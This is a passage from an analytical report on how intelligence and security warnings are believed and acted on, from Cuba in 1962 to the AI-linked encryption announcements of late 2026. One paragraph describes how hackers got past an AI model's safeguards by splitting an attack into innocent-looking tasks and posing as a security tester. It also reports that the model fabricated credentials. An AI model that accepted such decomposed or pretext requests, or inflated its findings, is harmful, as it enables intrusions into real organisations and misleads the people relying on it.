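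President Zelensky had the most to lose from ignoring the warning, and also from acting on it. In August 2022 he told *The Washington Post* that if he had publicly told Ukrainians to prepare for war, the country would have lost $7 billion a month from the previous October. That was about 40 percent of Ukraine's economic output, which was roughly $17 billion a month. He had an obvious reason to give a high figure, but investors and residents really were likely to leave. In late January 2022 he had complained publicly that talk of war was causing panic.

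His public calm therefore says little about what he believed, although the news site prm.ua reports that he, like most European leaders, failed to make the necessary preparations. Ukraine's armed forces did disperse some aircraft and air defences shortly before the attack, which helped these to survive the first strikes. Such steps frightened nobody because few people knew about them. (Microsoft, which was watching Russian hackers in Ukraine, also passed on warnings, as the next section explains.)

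In mid-February the American and British embassies left Kyiv after destroying secret equipment. Nasha Niva reports that the CIA's officers moved to western Ukraine and gave the Ukrainian security service several anti-tank missiles as a farewell present. The departure showed Ukrainians that both governments believed their own warning, since they would have looked ridiculous if no war had come. It was also discouraging, because it meant that Ukraine's friends did not expect Kyiv to hold out.

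### Crocus City Hall, 2024

On 7 March 2024 the American embassy in Moscow warned that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts, and advised Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. The US government also passed information to the Russian authorities. On 19 March Putin told his security service, the FSB, that such Western statements were provocative and resembled blackmail. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue just outside Moscow. The Islamic State group claimed responsibility.

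American and Russian accounts differ on how much the United States had told Russia. *The Washington Post*, citing unnamed American officials, reported that the United States had named Crocus City Hall as a possible target. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, said the information was too general to identify the attackers. Both statements could be true, because knowing the venue would have let Russia post more guards there but not arrest anyone.

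Russian officials may have believed the warning. On the day of the embassy's notice, the FSB announced that it had stopped an Islamic State attack on a synagogue, so it knew that the group was active. The 48 hours covered by the notice then passed without an attack. A security chief who had put extra guards on concert halls that weekend might well have sent them home before the attack on 22 March. A warning with a short deadline loses credibility once the deadline passes, even if the attackers have only postponed their plans. An AI developer that predicts when criminals will have a capability risks losing credibility in the same way.

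Putin had responded differently to an earlier tip. In December 2017 the CIA told Russia about a planned bombing in St Petersburg, and the FSB arrested the suspects. Putin phoned President Trump to thank him, and the Kremlin said the information had been enough to find the plotters. Relations between the two countries were much worse in 2024, after two years of war in Ukraine. But the 2017 tip was also easier to act on, because the FSB could check it by watching the suspects, without having to trust the CIA.

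The Americans gave both warnings under a policy known as the *duty to warn*. A 2015 directive sets out the current rules. If an American intelligence agency obtains credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping, it must warn the intended victims or those responsible for protecting them. The victims need not be American. The agency chooses a way to deliver the warning that protects its sources and methods, and it may deliver the warning anonymously. It can waive the duty if, for example, the warning would unduly endanger its own people or sources, or the victims already know of the threat.

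Under such a rule, an agency's decision to warn does not depend on whom it likes, so both its warnings and its silence become a little easier to interpret. The rule ensured that somebody sent the warning in 2024, though it did not overcome Putin's suspicion. If AI developers adopted a similar rule for foreign governments, they would have to replace the word "impending", because a developer may find a capability months before anyone plans to misuse it.

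### Why belief and action came apart

The table sets out what happened to the four warnings. The entries on belief are judgements, since leaders rarely reveal all they think.

| Warning | What recipients saw | Who checked it | Did they believe it? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Aerial photographs, with an expert to explain them | American interpreters; British officers took a closer look | Yes, among allied leaders | Supported the blockade; Canada delayed its alert |
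| Iraq, 2003 | Intercepts, satellite photographs and drawings | UN inspectors and the IAEA, who doubted or disproved parts of it | Divided; many suspected Iraq of something | Most of the Council wanted more inspections; the United States invaded anyway |
| Ukraine, 2021–22 | Scrubbed intelligence; public images of troops | Anyone could check the troops but not Putin's intentions | Mostly not in Paris and Berlin; unclear in Kyiv | Diplomacy, and a few quiet military moves |
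| Crocus City Hall, 2024 | A threat to concerts, reportedly with the venue's name | Russia's own services, if anyone | Unclear; Putin dismissed it publicly | Too little to stop the attack |

Better evidence would have helped more in some cases than in others. Diefenbaker had seen the photographs and still delayed. Zelensky might have stayed calm in public even with a copy of Putin's orders, because a public alarm would have done the same economic damage. But French officials might have changed their minds if they had seen how the Americans knew what Putin intended. Before working on more convincing proof, a developer should find out whether the recipient doubts the finding or dislikes the remedy.

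If the proposed remedy is what keeps a government from acting, the developer can suggest a cheaper one. In the earlier worked example, the government that had heard too many false alarms was only 24 percent sure of the danger after a warning, which was too little to justify precautions costing 30 percent of the harm they would prevent. If the developer had proposed a precaution costing 10 percent of that harm, such as installing patches early or checking backups, the same government should have taken it.

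## What has happened when scientists and companies carried the warning?

The warnings about Cuba, Iraq and Ukraine came from governments, which have embassies and spy satellites. Scientists and companies usually have only their expertise. In the Second World War, two physicists carried messages about the atomic bomb between governments, but only one succeeded. More recently, technology companies have often been the first to report cyberattacks by states, so their position is closer to an AI developer's.

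### Oliphant and the report in the safe

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, could make an atomic bomb. The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to check their conclusion. In July 1941 it reported that about 11 kilograms would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The British feared that Germany was working on a bomb too. They could hardly afford the factories in wartime, so they wanted the United States to take the finding seriously.

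The committee sent its minutes and reports to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American government's uranium committee, and heard almost nothing back. Mark Oliphant, who ran the physics department at Birmingham, flew to the United States in August on radar business and visited Briggs. By Oliphant's account, Briggs had put the papers in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant told the uranium committee to work on a bomb and nothing else. He then went to California to persuade Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate, who made the case for a bomb to scientists advising the government. On 9 October Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, presented the British findings to President Roosevelt, who approved a much larger effort.

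This story slightly overstates Oliphant's role. Bush and his deputy, James Conant, had seen a draft of the report in July and were waiting for the official copy, which arrived on 3 October. Oliphant probably saved some weeks or months by winning over the physicists whose opinion Bush would ask for, but he didn't rescue a lost document.

He managed this without any authority to negotiate about a bomb. His listeners knew his work and could repeat the calculations, and he was urging them to build a weapon that their country would own. Britain benefited less, because Washington cut back what it shared once the American project had overtaken the British one. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 restored cooperation, but it gave the United States a veto over Britain's commercial use of atomic energy after the war. It also forbade either country to pass information to a third without the other's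 consent.

### Bohr asks two leaders to tell Stalin

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist and Nobel laureate, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became an adviser to the bomb project. He expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb eventually. He argued that if Britain and the United States told Stalin about the project before using the weapon, the three countries might agree on how to control it. He thought an arms race was much more likely if Stalin found out for himself. Bohr wanted to reveal that the project existed, but not how to build a bomb.

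Bohr met both Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. The meeting with Churchill, in London on 16 May, went badly, and Bohr complained of being scolded like a schoolboy. Roosevelt spoke with him for more than an hour on 26 August and seemed sympathetic. But in September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and signed a note rejecting the proposal to tell the world about the bomb. The note also called for inquiries into Bohr's activities and for steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians", and Churchill privately wondered whether to have him confined.

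Part of the trouble was a letter from a Soviet physicist, Peter Kapitza, inviting Bohr to Moscow. Bohr had shown the letter to British intelligence and cleared his reply with them, but the contact still counted against him. Advisers to both leaders vouched for him, and nobody arrested him.

Soviet spies had already reported on the MAUD committee's work in 1941, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, was passing technical details to Moscow while Churchill worried about Bohr. So telling Stalin that the project existed would have given away very little, though there is good reason to doubt that he would have accepted controls in return.

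Bohr failed even though he was more eminent than Oliphant and saw more powerful people. Physicists could check Oliphant's claim, whereas Bohr was making a political forecast that nobody could check and asking leaders to give up an advantage they thought they had. Under the Quebec Agreement he also needed both Roosevelt and Churchill to agree, so Churchill's refusal was enough to stop him.

An AI developer that tells the US government to repair its software before a rival can attack it is in roughly Oliphant's position. If the developer also asks for permission to brief the rival, its position is more like Bohr's, and it should expect people to question its loyalty.

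### Microsoft and the file-wiping program

Microsoft's *Cyber threat activity in Ukraine* (2022) dates the discovery of FoxBlade, a program that was destroying data on Ukrainian computers, to 23 February 2022. Russian troops invaded the next morning. Microsoft notified Ukraine's cyber defence authority and within three hours had updated its virus detection to block the program, according to insideHPC. Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice-president, also contacted Anne Neuberger, the White House official responsible for cyber security. She asked the company to give details of the code to the Baltic states, Poland and other European countries, and CIO Dive adds that she made the introductions. (Both outlets were relaying an account in *The New York Times*.)

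The White House feared that the program would spread beyond Ukraine and damage NATO countries' armed forces or European banks. In 2017, Russian military hackers had released a program called NotPetya in Ukraine, and it spread and shut down companies around the world. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on 28 February that the new attacks had been "precisely targeted", according to SiliconANGLE's *New ‘FoxBlade’ malware used to target Ukraine before invasion* (2022). But the security company Symantec found the program on some machines in Latvia and Lithuania.

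Microsoft had the finding, and the home government supplied the contacts, since the White House knew whom to call in Warsaw or Riga. In the Mythos case, the White House did almost the reverse and tried to keep the list of recipients short. It had less reason to limit who knew about FoxBlade, because the attackers already had it.

The recipients also had to take very little on trust. A Polish laboratory could run the program on an isolated computer and watch it erase the disk. Customers who received Microsoft's updates automatically were protected even if they never heard the warning. The updates blocked the program even though Microsoft's first description of it was wrong. SiliconANGLE reported that a Microsoft notice of 23 February described FoxBlade as a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but a later Microsoft report lists it among programs that permanently destroyed files.

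The warning's effect is harder to judge. Microsoft counted nearly 40 separate destructive attacks on Ukraine between 23 February and 8 April, which wrecked hundreds of systems in dozens of organisations. The total might have been much higher without Microsoft's help, but most of the published evidence for that comes from the company itself, which sells security software.

### Mandiant names an army unit

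FoxBlade's victims could defend themselves without knowing who had sent it. The American security company Mandiant made a more contentious claim in February 2013, when it accused a unit of the Chinese army of stealing hundreds of terabytes of data from at least 141 organisations over seven years. Saying who is behind an attack is called *attribution*.

*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND, describes what Mandiant published. The company traced the thefts to four large networks in China and gave the locations of the buildings it thought the hackers used. It named the group APT1 and identified it as Unit 61398, part of the Chinese army's general staff. It also singled out three people and released more than 3,000 *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as internet addresses and the hashes of malicious files. Companies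 in any country could search their own records for these traces to check whether the same hackers had broken in.

Mandiant admitted that the hackers would read the report and abandon the addresses and files it listed, which would make them harder to spot. Carnegie and Carson would call this an adaptation cost. Mandiant published anyway because it thought other victims would coordinate better once they knew about the connection to China.

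China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless", and its defence ministry said the report lacked technical proof because hackers can use other people's internet addresses. Jeffrey Carr, who ran a rival American firm, objected that Mandiant had not properly ruled out other culprits or a *false flag*, an attack designed to incriminate someone else.

Hackers sometimes disguise their attacks as someone else's. In April 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts. Most people blamed the Islamic State at first, but by June the American company FireEye had traced the attack to a Russian group known as APT28.

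The US government soon publicly agreed with Mandiant. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five officers of Unit 61398. The indictment isn't independent confirmation, because the department published little of its evidence and could have drawn on Mandiant's. But readers who doubted Mandiant's conclusion could still use its 3,000 indicators.

### Intel tells its customers first

Mandiant released its report to everyone at once, but Intel had to choose whom to tell, and it chose those who could help with the repair. In June 2017 a researcher at Google found two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, in the design of computer processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. This leaves traces that a hostile program could use to read other programs' data, including another customer's data on a shared cloud server.

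Intel planned to announce the chip flaws on 9 January 2018 but had to do so on 3 January because the news leaked. By then it had been working on fixes with Google and others for months. It had also told companies including Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, according to *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Fox Business. A person familiar with the matter said Intel had also told Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud service. The US Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. Rob Joyce, the White House's top cyber security official, said the NSA had not known about them either.

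Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, thought it was a "near certainty" that Beijing had known, because Chinese authorities routinely monitor such conversations. Alibaba called the idea that it had passed anything on "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo said a nondisclosure agreement had protected the information. Nobody has found evidence of misuse.

Intel said that it had meant to inform the US government before 9 January, but that the leak came first. Even on that plan, the government would have had less than a week's notice, while some companies had six months. Intel also said that it had followed standard practice, according to HotHardware's *Intel Alerted Chinese Firms To Spectre-Meltdown Before The US Government*. This defence is fair, because governments don't repair processors. PubKGroup reports that members of Congress later asked the companies why they had kept the flaws from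 the government, and that most replied that they were bound to secrecy.

But the government was not ready to do its job once the news was out. Its response team first pointed the public to advice that the only complete fix was to replace the processor, and later told people to install patches instead. Smaller cloud companies were also unprepared. Joyent was still working on repairs weeks later, and Bryan Cantrill of the company complained that others had "a six-month head start".

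If Intel made the same choices now, the Chinese government might learn of the flaw without eavesdropping, because Chinese regulations from 2021 would probably require Lenovo to report such a flaw in its computers to the ministry. A company that follows normal industry practice could therefore inform the Chinese government months before its own. Anthropic avoided this with Mythos by putting Americans first, but this gave European governments the same complaint that American officials had made in 2018.

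### Anthropic reports an espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. The hackers got round the model's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for only a few decisions in each attack. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

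Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. It closed the accounts, notified the organisations it had identified as victims and contacted the authorities. By the end of November, a committee of the US House of Representatives had asked Dario Amodei to testify.

Security specialists were much less impressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that defenders could already detect the ordinary techniques it described. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, doubted attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. The AI scientist Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open-source competitors regulated out of existence. Anthropic also had to correct the report the next day, because it had said the model made thousands of requests per second, when it had made thousands in total,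 often several per second.

These criticisms are stronger against some of the report's claims than others. Anthropic had the conversations, so the claim it was best placed to make was that somebody had used Claude to attack companies. It even reported some embarrassing details that it would have left out of an advertisement, such as that Claude had invented passwords and presented public information as stolen secrets.

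The estimate of 80 to 90 percent is weaker, because it depends on how one counts the work and on what the hackers did outside Claude, where Anthropic could not see them. Tentler's doubt, however, has become harder to justify. AISI's test of Mythos Preview five months later makes such a campaign much easier to believe, though it can't confirm the earlier one because it involved a newer model.

The accusation against China had the least public support. Anthropic published its conclusion about China without the evidence for it, whereas Mandiant had spent years inside victims' networks and published thousands of traces. Davis and colleagues explain that investigators usually identify a group by linking its attacks over several years, because hackers reuse software and addresses. An AI developer sees what hackers type into its model, and may never have encountered the group before. Anthropic gave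 the group a new label, GTG-1002, without publicly matching it to any group that other companies follow. Companies often use different names for the same group. For example, Kaspersky calls APT28 Sofacy, Microsoft calls it Strontium and CrowdStrike calls it Fancy Bear.

Anthropic may have given the authorities more information than it gave the public, and it had reason not to teach other hackers how to fool its model. But it could easily have asked an established security company or a foreign cyber agency to examine its records and state publicly whether they supported the accusation.

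### Whose attacks go unreported

A company's warning can be accurate and still mislead if the company keeps quiet about similar cases. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) looked for this bias in 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres. They argue that the companies' reports are mainly marketing to clients who can pay. Human rights groups, journalists and dissidents rarely can, so the researchers expected companies to neglect attacks on these groups.

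Only 82 of the 629 company reports, or 13 percent, discussed a threat to such *civil society* targets. The threat was the main subject of 22 reports and a secondary subject of 30, and the other 30 only mentioned it. Eight company reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, and two of those mentioned civil society. Over roughly the same period, the number of countries where Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, detected spyware infrastructure grew from 12 to 51.

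These percentages alone don't prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hits civil society. The data on APT28 are more convincing because they allow a comparison between the group's targets and companies' reports about it. Civil society made up 21 percent of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns, close to the 24 percent for governments, and 36 percent in another campaign, which the company SecureWorks studied. Yet of 57 company reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned civil society and two made it a priority, so a newspaper editor who relied on them would have thought the group mostly threatened militaries and governments.

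The companies were also selective about whom they blamed. They attributed 18 campaigns against civil society to China, 11 to Russia, six to Iran and five to all other states, so 88 percent of the accusations were against three of America's main rivals. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to the same three countries and 11 to others, including Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

This pattern could arise even if every report were true. Suppose companies discovered 50 campaigns by America's rivals and 50 by everyone else, and published reports on 70 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. They would publish 35 reports about rivals and five about others, which are the numbers in the data. These publication rates are hypothetical, and the real gap between them may be smaller, since China, Russia and Iran do a great deal of hacking. But a government that counted such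 reports to learn who was attacking whom could be badly wrong even if it checked each one.

The comparison group is not neutral either. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, whose reports supply much of the independent data, and the study acknowledges that such centres choose to concentrate on civil society. It also says that its data cannot show why companies leave cases out. Zeltser defended the companies in Cybersecurity Dive, saying that they sometimes have to concentrate on their core mission and that publicly funded bodies should fill any gap. One objection, which the study would support, is that governments often do the hacking themselves.

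AI developers probably have a similar bias. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it loses few customers by accusing Chinese hackers. It would have much more to lose by publishing if it found an American agency's contractor or a friendly Gulf monarchy misusing Claude. Foreign governments should therefore not take a developer's silence about a country as a sign that nobody there is misusing its models.

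### Independent witness or state proxy?

People who work on attribution often say that companies are believed because they are not governments. Davis and colleagues make a strong case for this. States rarely publish their evidence, and they make accusations when it suits their policy. The study therefore proposed an international consortium of 20 to 40 technical and policy experts that would investigate major attacks and publish its evidence, with no government among its members. (Microsoft paid for the study and had proposed an international attribution body itself.)

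Companies are quicker to speak than governments. Romanosky (2017), in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Attacks*, notes that they don't have to weigh the diplomatic consequences and can combine information from many sources without worrying about classification. Other states can then cite a company's findings in talks with the accused state without making the accusation themselves. The same freedom makes companies less careful, since an accusation wins them publicity and governments have to deal with the diplomatic consequences.

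A company's word can even outweigh a government's. When the United States blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, credible companies offered other explanations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the uncertainty lasted for weeks and made it harder to hold North Korea to account. The US attribution is now widely accepted, but at the time the companies' independence helped people believe the wrong explanation.

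The opposite view is that companies are proxies for their home states. Sceptics can cite a 2015 speech in which the American defence secretary, Ash Carter, praised companies that expose hackers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Risky Business When Governments Do Not Attribute State Sponsored Cyberattacks* notes that when a company makes an accusation, the US government avoids the diplomatic consequences of making it itself. FireEye, which later bought Mandiant, had received money from the CIA's investment fund, and its chief executive had expressed reservations about publicising American operations.

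Companies' omissions support this view better than their funding does. Romanosky and Boudreaux (2021) note in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents* that American threat intelligence companies avoid openly attributing operations to the US government, although a public database listed 22 that it had at least partly sponsored. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a program that destroyed Iranian centrifuges. Researchers at Symantec, an American company, did much of the work of explaining how it functioned, but the report that the United States and Israel were behind it came from a *New York Times* journalist.

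The Russian company Kaspersky has faced the same suspicion. Its researchers are well regarded and have published on Russian-speaking hackers as well as American ones. Press reports still accused the company of ignoring Russian operations, and in 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's software.

Governments differ in whether they believe a company's warning. Nobody seems to have measured which governments believe which companies, but in individual cases a government's relations with the company's home state mattered a good deal. Polish officials had no reason to think that Microsoft was lying about the FoxBlade malware. Chinese officials would have rejected Mandiant's report however strong its evidence, because it accused their own army. A company's independence probably matters most to governments such as Brazil's or Indonesia's, which do not completely trust either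 the United States or China and have few investigators of their own.

Such a government can check whether companies from rival countries agree. In 2016 thieves stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Symantec, an American company, and Kaspersky, a Russian one, both found that the thieves' software reused code from Lazarus, a group that investigators link to North Korea. Even if both companies were proxies for their governments, they would be unlikely to invent the same story, so Bangladesh didn't need to decide whether either was one.

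The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr, in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, thinks that this untidy system of separate investigators has underrated advantages over a single international body. The Bangladesh case supports her view, but the system works only if several companies can see the evidence. Hackers leave traces on a victim's computers, which the victim can let any investigator examine, whereas the traces of a misused AI model are mostly on the developer's servers. Until developers let outsiders from more than one country look at those records, a foreign government that hears an accusation like Anthropic's will have only the developer's account of the evidence.

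## How did the warning about encryption travel in late 2026?

Two announcements about encryption came within three days of each other, and many people confused them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on *lattice problems*, the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards. On 2 December the US government announced that AI companies had privately reported other discoveries, which affect encryption already in use. Anyone can read the papers, but the privately reported discoveries were still secret on 4 December, so most governments had to judge them by what a few officials and companies chose to say.

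### The mathematics at risk

*Public-key* methods let a bank and a new customer agree on a secret key over a connection that strangers can read. Each side publishes one number and keeps a related one secret, and working out the secret number from the public one would take an ordinary computer far too long. The same methods produce the digital signatures on software updates.

RSA, which dates from the 1970s, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes some searching, and in RSA-2048 the number to factor has 617 digits. Elliptic-curve methods use a rule for adding two points on a curve to get a third. A user starts from an agreed point, adds it to itself a secret number of times and publishes the result. For a common 256-bit curve, the best public method for finding the secret number on an ordinary computer takes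 about 2¹²⁸ steps. An RSA key has to be 3,072 bits long to give the same protection, and elliptic curves are popular mainly because their keys are shorter.

A large enough quantum computer would break both methods quickly, so NIST has issued *post-quantum* standards that rely on other problems. The two most important are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, an attacker has to find the grid point nearest to a given position. This is easy on graph paper, but nobody knows a fast way to do it in so many dimensions, even with a quantum computer. Both standards use *structured* lattices, whose repeating pattern makes keys shorter but might also help an attacker.

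### Rumours, then four papers

In late November people in the technology industry began to speculate that an AI model could break RSA or similar encryption, and the talk went on for days (Tangermann, 2026, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*). Bitcoin fell on the rumour before the lattice papers appeared, according to *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026), an article reposted by Freedom Bunker. The papers would be an odd cause, because Bitcoin doesn't use lattice-based cryptography. The rumour may instead have been a garbled version of the private discoveries, but there is no public evidence either way.

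Matishak and Martin reported that Anthropic had shown its results to the US government and to outside experts before publishing them. The experts were the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers that assembled while the rumours were spreading. On the afternoon of 30 November, the magazine WIRED tried to calm people with a post saying that "despite doomsday rumors" the coming research seemed to affect post-quantum systems and not the encryption in wide use. Drudge Retort's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reproduces the post.

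The main result in Anthropic's papers is a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems faster than any known method, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. The review group found that at practical sizes the attack needs "vastly more computation than the best previously known attacks". The group called its scale "galactic", a word computer scientists use for an algorithm that is faster than the alternatives only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

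An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose the old attack on a key of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, while a new one takes 2 to the power of (*n*/2 + 500). The new attack is faster for every key size above 1,000, but for a key of size 600 it takes 2⁸⁰⁰ steps, while the old one takes 2⁶⁰⁰.

Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* summarises interviews in which five members of the group explained their view to Fortune. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM thought researchers might improve the attack but said the gap between theory and practice remained very large. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the NIST standards themselves. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, warned companies not to stop upgrading, since that would leave them with RSA, which a much smaller quantum computer could break.

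Some of these experts had a stake in the answer. Lyubashevsky helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so he was partly defending his own work. But few people outside that circle could have assessed the papers within days, and any cryptographer who distrusts the group can check its reasoning against the published text. A foreign ministry therefore had the claim, a review by named experts and the evidence within days, free of charge.

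### Two American statements on one day

At midday in London on 2 December, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wanted organisations to keep upgrading on the existing timetable. Later that day the NSA warned those who own, run or supply "national security systems", the networks that carry American military and intelligence secrets, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, and that these, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat".

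The NSA also signed a calmer statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House. The statement, posted on the NSA's website, says that recent advances in "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption concerned. The agencies reached this assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", so the companies that made the discoveries also helped judge how serious they were.

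The two statements conflict less than they appear to. Read literally, the joint statement would be true if the threat were immediate but narrow, or widespread but years away. The NSA was also writing for a different audience, people whose secrets must last for decades, and it warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted traffic to read later. Cryptographers have a rule of thumb that data is at risk if the years it must stay secret, plus the years needed to replace its encryption, exceed the years until somebody can break that encryption.

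Suppose replacement takes four years and a practical attack is 15 years away. A diplomatic cable that must stay secret for 25 years is already at risk, because 25 + 4 is more than 15. For card details that matter for only three years, the total is seven, so they are safe for now. An official could therefore truthfully tell a foreign ministry to hurry and a shopkeeper not to worry. But neither statement explained this, so to a hurried reader, one agency seemed to have signed two contradictory messages on the same day.

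### Clues in the guidance

With no details available, people searched the NSA's accompanying guidance for hints. Matishak and Martin report that the guidance tells operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods, including some that protect websites, sign software and secure cryptocurrencies. It doesn't say that anyone has broken these methods. None of them was approved for national security systems anyway, so their place on the list reveals very little about the discoveries.

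The advice on stopgaps is more informative. The guidance suggests that 3,072-bit RSA may be adequate for systems that cannot yet be upgraded. If someone had found a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, making the key 50% longer would offer poor protection. An attack on RSA, if there is one, therefore probably requires a lot of computing power or only modestly improves on known methods. This is weak evidence, because the NSA might have left its old advice unchanged to avoid giving a hint.

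The guidance also keeps the lattice standards at their highest security settings, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. Nic Carter, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, took this as a rebuke to people who had declared lattices dead after Anthropic's papers. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), he guessed that either a laboratory had found a faster way to break RSA or elliptic curves on ordinary computers, or the NSA had issued the warning because it was worried about the lattice papers after all. The British statements described below rule out his second explanation, and his first is still a guess.

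### Eight companies and a briefing

Late on 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle published a joint statement supporting the government's advice. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists all eight. Together, the companies run much of the world's cloud computing and make the main phones and browsers, so they could upgrade encryption for billions of people without waiting for any government.

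Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said more than the joint statement did. "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote on social media, adding that the company could not give all the details yet. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press report, quotes the post. Prince did not say who had briefed the company. Cloudflare carries a large share of the world's web traffic, which was a good reason to tell it early. It also sells security services, which gives it an interest in public concern. His post confirmed that a secret existed and that some private companies knew it, which would probably have been unwelcome news to security officials in countries that had not been told.

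### What Britain said

The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, responded within a day. In a published statement, he urged organisations with valuable data or critical systems to complete their most important upgrades by 1 January 2031. The NCSC, the NSA's closest partner, was keeping its existing target, although the NSA had said "immediately". Horne recommended "a measured approach" for most other users.

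On 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, gave journalists the most useful account so far of the private discoveries. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse said it concerned other algorithms in current use and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer.

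He also said there was no immediate threat, which is a stronger reassurance than the American phrase "immediate and widespread". He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and said it would remain "the domain of national security". This suggests that the attack needs resources only a state would have, though he did not say so.

Whitehouse's statement carries more weight than the companies' endorsement. The NCSC has no product to sell, and it belongs to GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, which employs mathematicians who could check such a claim. But "valid" could mean either that GCHQ had repeated the work or that it had accepted the NSA's judgement. A government that trusts GCHQ more than the NSA would want to know which, because GCHQ would be giving a second opinion only if it had repeated the work.

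### The reported request to pause research

The most contentious and least well supported claim is that the NSA recently asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team that cooperates closely with the agency. It appears in *NSA bad Open AI och Anthropic pausa kryptografiforskning, enligt New York Times* (2026), published by Techkoll, a Swedish site whose articles an AI writes and an editor reviews. Techkoll relied on a news aggregator's summary of a *New York Times* report, which relied on unnamed sources. The outline is probably right, since the *Times* would not lightly publish such a claim, but the exact terms of the request could easily have changed in the retelling.

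Techkoll also relays a *Financial Times* report that breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic led to the NSA's warning but had not compromised RSA-2048. If the report is correct, two of the eight companies that endorsed the warning were also its source, and Anthropic had one public finding and another in a classified channel in the same week.

The reported request goes further than the NSA's voluntary scheme for reviewing academic papers in the early 1980s, since a pause would stop the research itself. Few people outside the NSA would see what the small team found. There is a reasonable argument for a pause, because a model that can look for new attacks day and night may find one faster than anyone can replace the encryption. But the same research could also help defenders by showing that an old method is sound, or by revealing a flaw in a planned replacement while it is much easier to fix,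 before everyone has installed it. Anthropic's attack on HAWK helped defenders in this second way.

Foreign governments will also worry that the NSA, which reads foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, could keep a useful attack for itself if it controls the research. Many officials will remember that NIST withdrew a method for generating random numbers in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. But this time the NSA publicly told people to abandon the vulnerable methods, which makes any foreign ministry that follows the advice harder to spy on. An agency that mainly wanted to exploit the discoveries would have kept quiet, so the public warning is fairly good evidence that the NSA takes the danger seriously.

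The table sorts the main statements by how well supported they are.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | The lattice papers have no practical effect on today's security | Official; anyone can check the papers |
| By 2 December | Review group | The lattice attack is far too large to run | On the record, from named experts |
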